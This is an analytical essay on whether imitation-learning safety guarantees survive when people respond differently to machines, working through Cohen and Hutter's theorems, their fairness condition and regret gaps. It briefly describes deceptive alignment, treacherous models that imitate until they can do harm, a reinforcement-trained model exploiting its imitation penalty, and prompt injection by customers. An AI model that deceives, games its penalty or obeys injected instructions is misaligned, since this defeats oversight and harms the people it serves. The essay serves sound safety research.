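# Do imitation-based safety guarantees survive when people respond differently to machine actors?

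## What it means to make an AI safe by having it copy people

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to act as a particular person, or people in general, would act. The developer collects records of what people did and in what circumstances, then adjusts the machine until its choices match theirs. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the machine tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that score well on some measure of success. The machine can therefore arrive at a way of scoring well that no person would have chosen. Some researchers see imitation as a route to safety because a good imitator should not do this. They reason that if an employer can trust a person with a job, it can also trust a close enough copy of that person.

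Suppose a clerk answers customers' emails for a shop. She grants some refunds, refuses others, apologises for late parcels and occasionally forwards a threat to her manager. The shop trains a program on years of her correspondence to write the reply she would have written, given a new email and everything that came before it. The clerk is the *demonstrator*, the person whose behaviour the machine copies, and the program is the *imitator*. Each has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of interaction. The clerk's policy might be to refund a first complaint about a broken cup nine times in ten, and a fourth complaint from the same address one time in ten. The *environment* is everything that responds to the replies, mainly the customers but also the manager, the courier and the bank that processes the refunds.

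*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines a policy as a function that takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each possible action. An environment takes the same history plus the latest action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. The two alternate, and together they determine the probability of any sequence of actions and observations, so changing either one changes those probabilities.

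The *human baseline* is how often a given bad event happens when the person does the job. If the shop pays out on a fraudulent claim in one out of every two hundred conversations the clerk handles, the baseline for that event is one in two hundred. A program is "as safe as the clerk" if the event happens no more often, or not much more often, when the program does the job.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small simulation. An employee of an expensive travel agency picks restaurants for three fussy clients, deciding for each evening whether the place should have a Michelin star, vegetarian dishes and so on. A client quits once the run of recommendations fits some other set of tastes more than a hundred times better than it fits the client's own. Clients hardly ever quit when the employee chooses. A program that imitates her learns her habits, and the more its plausible models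 of her differ, the more often it hands the choice back to her. In twenty runs of roughly 12,000 requests each, it consulted her about 487 times per run and no client quit. However, the simulated clients respond only to the recommendations, whereas a real client who learned that a program had taken over might quit even if the recommendations were just as good.

### Three promises

"Safe because it copies a safe person" can stand for three different promises, and discussions of imitation often run them together.

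The most modest claim is that the machine takes the same actions in the same situations. Given the same email and the same past correspondence, the program replies as the clerk would, with the same probabilities. This claim is only about the policy, so a developer can check it without any customers present, by holding back part of the clerk's records from training and comparing her replies with the program's.

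A stronger promise is that the same events follow as under the clerk, with the same number of frauds, lost customers and lawsuits. Users of an imitator usually want this, and Cohen and colleagues start from it, saying we would like events to "unfold similarly". Matching actions on past records does not ensure it, partly because mistakes compound. An odd reply provokes an odd answer, and the program is then in a conversation unlike any the clerk had, with few relevant examples to copy. Cohen and colleagues cite a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. If the imitator errs at a rate of ε per action in the situations the demonstrator meets, its expected errors over an episode of T steps can reach T²ε. With twenty replies and one error per thousand, the bound is 0.4 expected errors per conversation. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the figure would be 0.02.

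The events will also differ if customers write different emails to a program than they wrote to the clerk. Better training can't prevent this, because it happens even when the program copies her policy perfectly.

The most demanding promise is that nobody gains more by misusing the machine than by misusing the person. A customer might, for example, falsely claim that a parcel arrived broken. Most of the clerk's correspondence comes from honest people, so a program can match her on nearly all of it and yet may pay out every time on a kind of lie that she would have caught by the second email. The shop's losses can stay the same as long as customers remain honest. That would satisfy the promise about events, which depends only on the customers the program actually meets, but not the promise about misuse, which covers anything they might try. The following sections test each of these promises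 against what people do when they face a machine.

### The argument that imitators will not destroy humanity

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an article for *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a highly advanced program trained only to imitate humans would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. By total control they mean a position that leaves everyone else defenceless.

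No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few of the humans who might have gained it would have accepted human extinction. A program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human on both counts, and anyone could tell the two apart. But an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so it will probably not do these things. Cohen and Hutter add that the training pushes the learner towards being indistinguishable from people, which is a safe target, so anyone who predicts catastrophe must explain carefully how such training would miss it.

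They then rebut six such accounts. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's Attention Director, a subprogram that steers the predictor's attention seizes resources to predict better. In Paul Christiano's Cartesian Demon, the predictor gives weight to the hypothesis that scheming intelligences are producing its data. In David Krueger's Simplicity of Optimality, the imitator learns to plan optimally instead of planning as people do. In Gwern Branwen's Character Destiny, the imitator treats its own text as the opening of a story about a machine takeover. In Yudkowsky's later Rational Subroutine, the planning ability the imitator needs to simulate human planners starts to plan for itself. In the Deceptive Alignment of Evan Hubinger and colleagues, an inner agent imitates faithfully during training and pursues other goals afterwards.

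*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that imitation could be unsafe because human decisions come out of planning, so a good imitator will probably learn some planning process, though perhaps not quite the right one. People plan over a limited stretch of time, but the imitator might learn to plan without that limit, and such a planner could seek power for almost any purpose. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data. They argue that even the most painstaking human work, such as hours of agonising over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing the world to be sure of the result, and that a program capable of seizing the world should be able to detect the difference.

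Like the other five objections, this one concerns what goes on inside the imitator rather than how other people respond to it. This focus is natural for researchers who worry about hidden goals, but it leaves one of the argument's premises largely unexamined.

The argument's premise is that no human has ever gained total control. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Cohen and Hutter, a commenter named Matthew, who agrees that imitators are probably safe, objected that humans have failed to take over the world because they lacked the ability, not the will. If so, we can learn almost nothing from history about what a person with the ability would do. Another participant replied that people mostly do not want that much, and that someone handed ten million dollars would rather invest it quietly than gamble for ten trillion. Matthew doubted this and said he would be surprised if fewer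 than a tenth of people would take the ten trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

Much of what Matthew calls ability depends on other people. Would-be rulers of the world need followers who obey and rivals who fail to combine, and so far rivals have always stopped them. The premise that few people would accept extinction concerns human dispositions, which a good copy shares, but the premise that nobody has gained total control concerns events, which depend on both human policies and human surroundings. Cohen and Hutter connect the two premises by saying that an imitator in total control would be a bad imitation. This holds if the same actions lead to the same results. But if people resisted a machine less than they resist an ambitious man, or noticed its advance later, a faithful copy of the ambitious man could get further than he did. Suspicion of machines might equally stop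 the copy sooner.

Their conclusion may well survive this, because most people never try for anything like total control, and the premise about extinction does not depend on what others do. Arguments about ordinary harms have a much smaller margin for error than arguments about extinction, because the claim is usually that the machine will stay close to the person's own modest rate of harm.

The clerk's one fraud in two hundred is such a rate, and it depended partly on how other people treated her. Her customers knew that a person was reading. Some who might have lied were ashamed to lie to her, and others feared that she would remember them. When she made a mistake, some forgave it because she was polite and plainly overworked, and others complained to her manager, who could reprimand her. The human record in general was formed the same way, among people who knew they were dealing with a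 person and trusted, resisted, punished or forgave accordingly. A guarantee that applies this record to a machine assumes that people will treat the machine the same way. The formal theorem on imitation states this assumption explicitly as a condition of fairness.

### How far current systems are from pure imitators

The way developers build today's systems further limits the argument. A large language model starts out as something close to an imitator. In pre-training, the first phase, it learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the result as a mixture of speakers. The text so far makes some kinds of speaker more likely than others, and the model continues as one of them might. With enough representative data, its predictions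 approach the real distribution of what people write. Even at this stage, the model is imitating many people rather than a single demonstrator.

Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to make it a useful assistant. Much of this is reinforcement learning, and its share has grown. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up next-word prediction, followed by a shift towards adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer* page reports that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, a 2026 coding model built on an existing open model, went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour came from this training, some of which was still prediction, but few people would call such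 a system a copy of a programmer.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the resulting distance. It uses transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and measures how much probability each model gave to what each participant did. Models nearly always predicted people less well after post-training. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, and choices in a laboratory task are quite different from a clerk's decisions about refunds. But the drop grew across four generations of the Qwen family of open models, from 0.02 to 0.04, then 0.13, then 0.16 for the instruction-following versions.

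Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, put more emphasis on the human traits that survive post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which remains recognisably human in many ways. They point out that models reuse the same internal representations for the Assistant as for characters in their training text. They expect that much heavier post-training would make models less like their predictive starting point, though they had not noticed their account growing less useful during 2025. Even if they are right, the Assistant is a composite drawn partly from fictional machines, so there is no real person whose conduct in a job could serve as its baseline.

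Many developers tie the reinforcement learner to the imitator with a penalty that grows as the learner's probabilities move away from the imitator's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may not preserve the guarantee. Suppose the clerk would never send one customer's address to another. An imitator that has never seen anyone ask for this cannot rule it out, and might give it a chance of one in a thousand. If the penalty were measured against the clerk, a system that sent the address would incur an infinite penalty. Because it is measured against her imitation, sending the address with certainty adds only about ten bits, once, and a large enough reward will outweigh that. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, by reinforcement under such a penalty, and found that it exploited the imitator's failure to rule out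 simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

For most current products, then, the human safety record is evidence for the safety of at most the behaviour that prediction of human text still governs. Cohen and Hutter would not dispute this. They contrast their imitators sharply with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they regard as dangerous, and they want regulators to treat the two differently. But further training can bring a model closer to people when that is its aim. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model trained further on human choices in experiments. On tasks it had never seen, it predicted people better than its starting model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. A developer who wants to rely on the safety record of a clerk, or of humanity, has to show that the model's further training had this aim.

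## Finding the assumption that others treat the machine as they would the person

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the paper with the travel agency, formalizes the promise that events will unfold as they would under the person. Cohen and colleagues note that earlier proofs about imitation all let the imitator start afresh. If it wrecks the car, it gets an identical new one. Many jobs don't allow this. In their example, a sales representative who emails possible clients cannot restart a relationship that has gone wrong, and the shop's clerk is in much the same position. Cohen and colleagues therefore study an imitator that at first knows nothing of its demonstrator, learns on the job and cannot start over after a mistake.

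They describe one such imitator and prove five theorems about it. The assumption about how other people respond first appears in the fourth theorem, where it is easy to miss because it is stated as a condition on a piece of bookkeeping.

### How the imitator picks an action

The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a complete policy with a prior weight, a number for how plausible it is before any evidence. The list can be infinite. One option in the paper is to include every program that computes a policy, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step either the imitator or the demonstrator chooses the action, and the history records which one did, with 0 for the imitator and 1 for the demonstrator. These entries make up the *query record*.

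Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to her action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. In symbols, for a model π:

new weight of π ∝ prior weight of π × the product of π(action | history so far) over all steps where the demonstrator acted

The imitator's own actions carry no information about her, so it leaves them out.

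Next it ranks the models by weight and drops any model whose weight is less than α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more models. Suppose the shop's program has three models left of how the clerk treats a fourth complaint from the same address: a strict clerk with weight 0.90, a lenient clerk with 0.09 and an erratic clerk with 0.01. If α is 0.05, the lenient model stays because its weight is above the threshold of 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0495. The erratic model is dropped because its weight is below its threshold of 0.05.

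For each possible action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. Because the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one. The imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the probability left over. The table shows the result if the strict model is exactly right about the clerk.

| Reply to a fourth complaint | Strict model (the true one) | Lenient model | Program acting alone | Total, including the clerk's answers |
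|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Refuse | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.8125 |
| Forward to the manager | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |

The minimums add up to 0.75, so the program asks the clerk a quarter of the time. The probability of a refund is then 0.125, compared with the clerk's own 0.10. The ratio is 1.25, or one plus the query probability. No action can exceed that ratio while the true model stays in the set, because the program's own probability for an action is never above hers and the queries add at most a quarter of hers. The safety proof depends on this bound.

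The travel-agency simulation shows how cautious the rule is. After 1,000 steps, the remaining models gave one combination of restaurant features probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The program used the lowest, 0.11, which was half the 0.22 given by the best-supported model.

### What the five theorems establish

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, A the number of possible actions and θ the probability of a query at a given step. One quantity appears in nearly all the bounds:

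S = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Theorem 1 says that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most S. Because this sum is finite, queries must become rarer, but they need not stop. An imitator that queried with probability 1/√t at step t would keep querying forever and still satisfy the theorem.

Theorem 2 shows that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy never drops out of the set of surviving models, where w is the true policy's prior weight. The travel-agency simulation had about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, so with equal prior weights the chance of losing the true policy was at most about five in a billion.

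Theorem 3 shows that if the true policy stays in the set, the program's choices converge on the demonstrator's. If the total difference between the program's own action probabilities and hers is cubed at each step, the expected sum of these cubes over all time is at most S/(1 − α/w).

Theorem 4 moves from actions to events. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average evidence that a record of actions and responses would give an observer that the imitator had been acting and not the demonstrator. Over the first t steps, again while the true policy stays in the set, this evidence is at most

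S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

The total can grow, but more slowly than t, so the average evidence per step shrinks towards zero. Any event that can happen under the imitator can also happen under the demonstrator, though the reverse may not be true.

Theorem 5 is the safety result. Take any bad event that would have had probability p over t steps if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true policy still in the set, is at most

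t²S / [log(t²S / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) S^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

The bound goes to zero as p does, but very slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. Adding α/w covers the case where the true policy has dropped out.

The formula is far too loose to give useful numbers. By the proof, it can fall below one, and so rule anything out, only if p is smaller than e^(−(t²S)^(1/3)). In a tiny problem with two actions, two equally weighted models, an α of 0.01 and fifty steps, S is 120 million, so p has to be below e^(−6,700). The clerk's rate of one fraud in two hundred is far above that. The theorem is more useful for events the demonstrator would never cause, because a probability of zero stays at zero, apart from the α/w term. In practice the imitator can do far better than the bounds. In the travel-agency simulation, the program asked its employee fewer than 500 times per run, although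 S was about 10⁵⁰.

### The conditions that the authors worry about

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. The demonstrator's true policy has to be on the list of models, which they consider infeasible in many contexts because any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They also suggest, but do not prove, that an imitator whose best model rarely causes some bad event will rarely cause it either.

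The other weakness is the choice of α. They advise setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, but w is the weight of a policy that the developer does not know, and they have no general advice on how to estimate it. A developer who sets α too high may lose the true model. Setting it low increases S, which grows with the fourth power of 1/w because α has to shrink along with w. They argue informally that a period at the start in which only the demonstrator acts would usually help, because it raises the weight of the true model before the program takes over.

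Paul Christiano pressed this second point in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which Cohen posted to the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen. Christiano worried that a long list of wrong models could take turns proposing something catastrophic, so that the imitator would need a separate query to eliminate each one. Cohen agreed that his imitator would do no better than this in such a case, and that the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the case preposterous in the real world, where the first paragraph of text would rule out at least half of the wrong models. Christiano was less sure, because a faithful model of a person might take a hundred more bits to write down than a treacherous one, which imitates well until it has a chance to do harm. The treacherous model would then start with about 10³⁰ times the weight of the faithful one, and a number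 of queries in proportion to that would be unworkable. Cohen guessed that the faithful model would be shorter, but neither had a proof.

Some newer work relaxes the requirement that the true policy be on the list. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that a demonstrator outside the list limits learning from fixed records even when the task is a single decision, where one mistake cannot lead to another. It also shows that a program that keeps learning online still scores close to the demonstrator if the mismatch is related to the reward in a particular way. This is reassuring about average performance but less so about rare disasters, because they have little effect on an average.

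Nobody can yet run the theorems' imitator at scale. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues call it intractable and leave open how to approximate it. They say a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of surviving candidates, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every serious candidate. They add that no leading language model learns in this way. Anyone who cites the theorems in support of a deployed product is therefore arguing by analogy, and has to check that the analogy includes the condition that others treat the machine as they would the person.

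### The condition on the query record

Theorems 4 and 5 hold only if the environment is *fair*. Under the paper's Definition 11, an environment is fair if its response to an action does not depend on the query record, meaning on who chose this action or any earlier one. In a fair shop, a customer who receives a given refusal sends each possible reply with the same probability whether the clerk or the program decided to refuse.

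The same definition applies to the demonstrator. When the program consults the clerk about the fortieth email in a conversation, she has to answer as she would have if she had written the previous thirty-nine replies herself. A real clerk might instead be extra generous to a customer she thinks the program has treated badly, or give less thought to a conversation she doesn't regard as hers.

Cohen and colleagues describe fair environments, roughly, as ones without "access to the imitator's internals", but their definition requires much more than that. Customers cannot inspect a program's memory, so they fit the rough description almost automatically. They can still treat the program differently from a person if a line at the top of the email reads "written by our automated assistant".

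The proof needs the condition because the probability of a whole conversation is a long product. It alternates the actor's probability for each reply with the customer's probability for each response. To compare the program with the clerk, one divides the product for the program by the product for the clerk. In a fair environment every response has the same probability in both products, so the customer's terms all cancel. Only the ratios for the replies remain, each of which is at most 1 + θ, and a conversation is therefore at most

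(1 + θ₁) × (1 + θ₂) × … × (1 + θ_t)

times as likely under the program as under the clerk. Theorem 5 follows from this product and the limit on queries in Theorem 1. The proof of Theorem 4 cancels the same terms inside a logarithm.

If customers respond differently to a machine than to a person, their terms do not cancel. Each step leaves an extra factor, the probability of the customer's response to a machine divided by its probability to a person. Neither the learning rule nor the queries control this factor.

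Cohen and colleagues write that similar events are "impossible if the environment discriminates between" the imitator and the demonstrator, and that in that case "it's unclear what imitation accomplishes". They then assume fairness and prove their results. This is reasonable in a paper about learning, but it leaves readers to work out whether a given environment is fair.

Theorems 1 to 3 do not assume that customers treat the program as they would the clerk. They compare the program with the clerk after whatever history actually arises, so customers may be rude to the program, lie to it or hang up on it, and it will still converge on what she would do in the same conversation. The promise of matching actions therefore holds even when a notice tells customers they are dealing with a program, at least for this imitator, which can ask the clerk about anything new. The promise of similar events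 no longer holds, because Cohen and Hutter rely on the program being indistinguishable from the clerk. Training can pursue that only in the program's actions, and the notice lets customers tell the two apart however well the program writes.

Small details can decide whether an arrangement is fair. If each email carries its writer's name, the environment is unfair once customers respond differently depending on the name. If the emails are unlabelled and customers guess the writer from the wording, the environment is still fair, because the same wording leads to the same guess whether the clerk or the program wrote it. If they guess from the speed of the reply, the environment is unfair unless the program also copies the clerk's delays, in which case the delay is part of the action. An assessor can check each case by asking what would change on the customer's side if someone else had chosen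 exactly the same reply.

### What an unfair environment costs

"Impossible" is too strong if customers treat the program only slightly differently, because events should then differ only slightly too. Cohen and colleagues do not calculate how much events would differ. The two bounds below apply standard probability arguments to their setting and do not appear in their paper.

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Let a be this distance between the program's choice of reply and the clerk's after the same history, so that a measures how badly the program copies her in one step. Let r be the distance between customers' responses to the program and to the clerk after the same history and the same reply, so that r is the response shift in one step.

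Now imagine two conversations side by side, one with the clerk and one with the program, and let them stay identical for as long as the probabilities allow. At any step before they have parted, the replies differ with probability at most a. If the replies are the same, the responses differ with probability at most r. After T steps, the chance that the conversations have parted is at most T times the sum of the two. An event can be more likely in one than in the other only because some pairs have parted, so

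difference in the probability of any event ≤ T × a + T × r

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) applies the same arithmetic to machines that plan with a learned, imperfect model of the world. It bounds the damage by adding the error in the model to the change in the policy at each step. Ross and Bagnell's T²ε is also related to this sum, but it is larger by a factor of T because it counts errors, and a conversation that has gone off course can produce an error at every remaining step.

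Suppose a conversation has 50 steps, the program's mismatch is 0.0001 per step and the response shift is 0.02 per step. The mismatch adds 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 to the bound, and the response shift adds 50 × 0.02 = 1.0. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound excludes nothing. If 0.02 is the most that responses shift at any step, multiplying the per-step chances that the two conversations stay the same reduces the 1.0 to 0.64. That is hardly more useful when the baseline fraud rate is one in two hundred, or 0.005.

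These numbers are invented, but they show where effort is worthwhile. A developer who made the program a perfect copy of the clerk would reduce the sum only from 1.005 to 1.0. The response term would fall to 0.005 only if the label changed no more than one response in ten thousand, and an assessor would need a very large trial to establish that.

A bound of 1.0 allows for the worst case, in which every changed response pushes the conversation towards fraud, but it does not predict that case. Most changed responses in a real shop would be harmless, such as a customer leaving out "thank you", and some would make fraud less likely. The bound shows only that good imitation cannot by itself rule out a large change, so evidence about the size of the change has to come from studying the responses.

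The argument makes that study easier in one respect: it needs r only as an average over the conversations the clerk would have had, because it covers only pairs that have not yet diverged. An experimenter can therefore take the clerk's own conversations, hold the replies fixed and vary the label. Setting T to fifty steps is right if each conversation stands alone. If customers remember how the program treated them, or tell each other, T has to cover the whole history of conversations. Customers who look for replies to exploit need separate treatment, because they are responding to the program's whole policy.

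The sum works poorly for rare events, even when r is small. If the clerk would cause some disaster once in a million conversations, adding 0.005 to its probability makes it about five thousand times as likely. Ratios work better, and the proof of Theorem 5 uses them. Suppose that, after the same history and reply, no response is more than 1.05 times as likely towards the program as towards the clerk. Then each step multiplies the probability of any conversation by at most 1.05, on top of the factor 1 + θ for the program's own choices. Over 50 steps, the responses multiply the risk of any event by at most 1.05⁵⁰, which is about 11.5. A risk of one in a million becomes at most about 11.5 in a million, and the clerk's fraud rate of one in two hundred becomes at most about six in a hundred.

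The 1.05 affects the product in the same way as a θ stuck at 0.05. In a fair environment, θ falls as the program learns, so the risk per step gets closer to the clerk's. But learning about the clerk doesn't change how customers feel about machines, so the factor from their responses compounds for as long as they feel that way. A ratio of 1.05 allows the risk to grow by a factor of 1.6 over 10 steps and more than 17,000 over 200.

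No finite ratio bound holds if people give some response only to machines. For example, a customer might paste in hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. Nobody would send these to a clerk, so their probability is zero in her conversations but positive in the program's, and no finite multiple of zero is positive. Events that could never have happened to her then become possible, including the zero-probability events for which Theorem 5 was most useful. The additive bound is less affected. If such a message arrives at one step in ten thousand, it adds at most 0.005 to the bound over fifty steps.

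One kind of guarantee holds even when people treat the program differently from the clerk. As long as the true policy stays in the surviving set, the program takes an action after a given history only if the clerk might take it after the same history. If she would never send out a customer's address, whatever anyone wrote to her, the program won't either, however strangely people treat it. Cohen and colleagues rely on the same property in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, where they propose this cautious imitator as the standard that restrains a reinforcement learner. They hope to rule out anything the demonstrators would never attempt. Because an attempt is an action, that guarantee holds however the environment responds. But most of the harms a shop worries about also depend on what customers do. For example, the clerk sometimes pays a fraudulent claim, and how often she does depends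 on how often people submit one.

### One label for everyone

A shop can use a label and still have a fair environment. Suppose it puts "automated assistant" at the top of every email in the channel, including those the clerk writes when the program consults her. Customers can then respond only to the replies themselves, so the same reply gets the same response whoever chose it, and the environment is fair. If the clerk also ignores who wrote the earlier replies, all five theorems apply.

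But the theorems compare the program with the demonstrator *in the same environment*, and that environment now includes the label. The human baseline in Theorem 5 is therefore the rate of fraud when the clerk answers every email herself while customers believe they are writing to a machine. Nobody has observed this rate, since her rate of one in two hundred comes from customers who knew a person was reading.

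There are therefore three rates: the clerk's under her own name, the clerk's under the label, and the program's under the label. The theorems connect the program's rate to the clerk's under the label, but the shop's records are of the clerk under her own name. To compare the program with those records, the shop has to allow for the response shift. A constant label thus moves the shift from the conditions of the theorem into the baseline. The same bounds apply as when the environment was unfair. With the invented numbers, the program's mismatch accounts for 0.005 and the label for up to 1.0.

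This makes it easy to give a misleading guarantee without saying anything false. A developer can correctly claim that the environment is fair, because one notice covers everything, and that the clerk's record is one fraud in two hundred. But these claims concern two different environments, so together they imply nothing about the program's rate of fraud. An assessor should ask what label the demonstrator was working under when the shop collected the record.

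The clerk may also behave differently when she is labelled as a machine. If people who think they are writing to a machine send short, blunt or abusive messages, she will face conversations that were rare before, and her old correspondence will contain few examples of how she handles them. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the demonstrations include the situations the imitator will meet. The imitator in the theorems handles it by asking her, which a program trained once on old emails cannot do.

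*Learning When to Stop* (2026) offers another way to handle unfamiliar conversations. It studies an imitator that may stop when the environment after training differs in any way from the one in the demonstrations. Its main results assume the same expert in both environments, but the paper extends them to a case where the demonstrators in the two environments behave differently. That case fits a clerk whose manner changes once customers take her for a machine. Stopping at the right time would help the program avoid guessing what she would do, but it would not show how often customers would have cheated her if she had been labeled a machine.

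The shop could find out directly by having the clerk work labelled as a machine for a while and counting the frauds, although this would mean deceiving customers. Without such a trial, it has to start from her ordinary record and estimate how much the label changes what people do.

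## Checking what happens when others adapt to the machine's behaviour

So far, customers have treated the program differently because of its label. They can also study its replies, work out which requests it grants, and send more of those. Their behaviour then depends on the program's policy as well as its label, and this can lead to situations the demonstrator never met. Her records don't cover those situations, so the program can fail even if it copies every recorded choice perfectly.

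Suppose a dealer sells second-hand bicycles that cost her £70 each, and asks £100. Local cyclists know that she walks away from offers below £60, so no buyer in her records opens lower. For simplicity, assume that every recorded buyer opened at exactly £60 and that she countered with £80, halfway to her asking price. A program trained on these records learns to answer £60 with £80, but the records don't determine how it will answer an offer of £20, because at least three rules fit them perfectly.

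| Rule | Result when a buyer opens at £20 | Dealer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away from anything below £60 (her actual rule) | No sale | £0 |
| Ask for £80 whatever the opening | Sale at £80, if the buyer agrees | £10 |
| Meet the buyer halfway to £100 | Sale at £60 | −£10 |

All three rules would score perfectly on a test using held-back records. Which one the program learns depends on the training method, and "meet halfway" is a simple rule that many methods might favour. If it learns that rule, the dealer loses nothing until the first buyer offers £20, gets a £60 bicycle and tells his friends. Her average profit is £10 minus £20 times the share of buyers who open at £20, so it falls to zero when half of them do. The fairness condition in the imitation theorem excludes such buyers, because they make the program an offer they would not have made to the dealer.

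### The value gap and the regret gap

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) explains precisely how a learner with a perfect record can still have a large weakness. The learner is a coordinator that recommends actions to a group, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. It learns from records of an earlier coordinator, the demonstrator. Some group members follow every recommendation, while strategic members ignore a recommendation whenever doing so benefits them.

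Let J_i(σ) be the total payoff that member i can expect when everyone follows coordinator σ. Let J_i(σ, φ) be the same member's payoff when i alone departs from the recommendations according to some rule φ, such as taking the motorway whenever the app suggests a back road. Then

value gap = max over i of [J_i(demonstrator) − J_i(copy)]

regret(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)]

regret gap = regret(copy) − regret(demonstrator)

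If the value gap is zero or less and all drivers obey the new app, none of them is worse off than with the old one. If the regret gap is zero or less, the most any driver can gain by ignoring the new app is no more than the most any driver could gain by ignoring the old one.

To see how the two are related, take what one member gains by departing from the copy's recommendations and split it into three parts:

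J_i(copy, φ) − J_i(copy) =
[J_i(copy, φ) − J_i(demonstrator, φ)]
\+ [J_i(demonstrator, φ) − J_i(demonstrator)]
\+ [J_i(demonstrator) − J_i(copy)]

The last bracket is the ordinary value gap for that member, and good imitation makes it small. The middle bracket is what the member could already have gained by deviating from the demonstrator's recommendations, which the learner cannot control. The first bracket compares the copy with the demonstrator after the member has deviated. The group may then be in situations that the records do not contain, so a close match on the records does not limit this bracket.

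### Theorem 4.3 and the unvisited state

Theorem 4.3 shows that there is a game in which the copy encounters every situation and takes every action exactly as often as the demonstrator, yet the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game.

The game has two players who always receive the same payoff, and each chooses among three actions at every step. At the start, the demonstrator recommends action 1 to both. If they obey, they follow a path with zero payoff, which is the only path in the records. If the first player takes action 2 instead, the game moves to a state called s₁. The demonstrator would recommend action 3 to both players there, but the copy has no records of s₁ and recommends action 1.

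The first player can now gain by taking action 2 again. Under the copy, the second player takes action 1 as told, and this combination leads to a path that gives a reward of 1 at each later step, or H − 2 in total for a game of H steps. Under the demonstrator, the second player would have taken action 3, and the first player would have gained nothing by departing. The demonstrator's regret is therefore 0 and the copy's is H − 2, which is 8 in a game of ten steps and 98 in a game of a hundred. The first bracket of the decomposition accounts for all of the copy's regret. More records of the same kind would not help, because none of them would include s₁.

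The theorem proves that a perfect copy can give people a strong incentive to depart from its recommendations. But the departure in this game makes both players better off, so the example does not show that departing harms anyone.

### From a coordinator to a single agent

Unlike a coordinator, a program that haggles with buyers gives them no recommendations to obey. The decomposition still works if we replace obeying with its nearest equivalent, behaving as buyers do in the dealer's records, and departing with behaving in any other way. Suppose each bicycle is worth £90 to its buyer. Opening at £60 earns the buyer £10 with either seller. Opening at £20 earns £30 with a program that meets buyers halfway and nothing with the dealer, who walks away. The three brackets are 30 − 0, 0 − 10 and 10 − 10, which add up to the £20 the buyer gains by switching to the low offer with the program.

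The core of the argument also carries over, because it only requires that someone other than the learner can choose to enter an unrecorded situation. Tang and colleagues also prove that the value gap and the regret gap are equal for a single agent in an environment that does not adapt, so any difference between them comes entirely from other people's freedom to change what they do.

However, the regret gap measures the counterpart's gain, which may not equal the loss to the program's owner. When a buyer and seller haggle over a price, the two are equal, because every pound the buyer saves comes from the seller. But when a customer discovers that the program answers short questions faster and shortens hers, both she and the shop gain.

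Tang and colleagues' example also starts from an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by departing from the demonstrator's recommendations. This is rare in ordinary working life. The clerk from the earlier sections may refund any broken cup without asking for a photograph, so her customers could always have lied to her. A faithful copy does the same, and its regret gap on this point is zero. But the shop loses more money if customers who were ashamed to lie to her are willing to lie to a program. The regret gap doesn't capture this loss because it compares the opportunities that two policies offer, not how many people take them.

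A small regret gap does not guarantee good work either. A program that refused every offer would leave buyers with nothing to gain by haggling differently, but it would never sell a bicycle. Tang and colleagues prove that if the regret gap is zero for every possible payoff function and every possible departure, the value gap is also zero. An assessor who has checked only one set of payoffs should measure both gaps.

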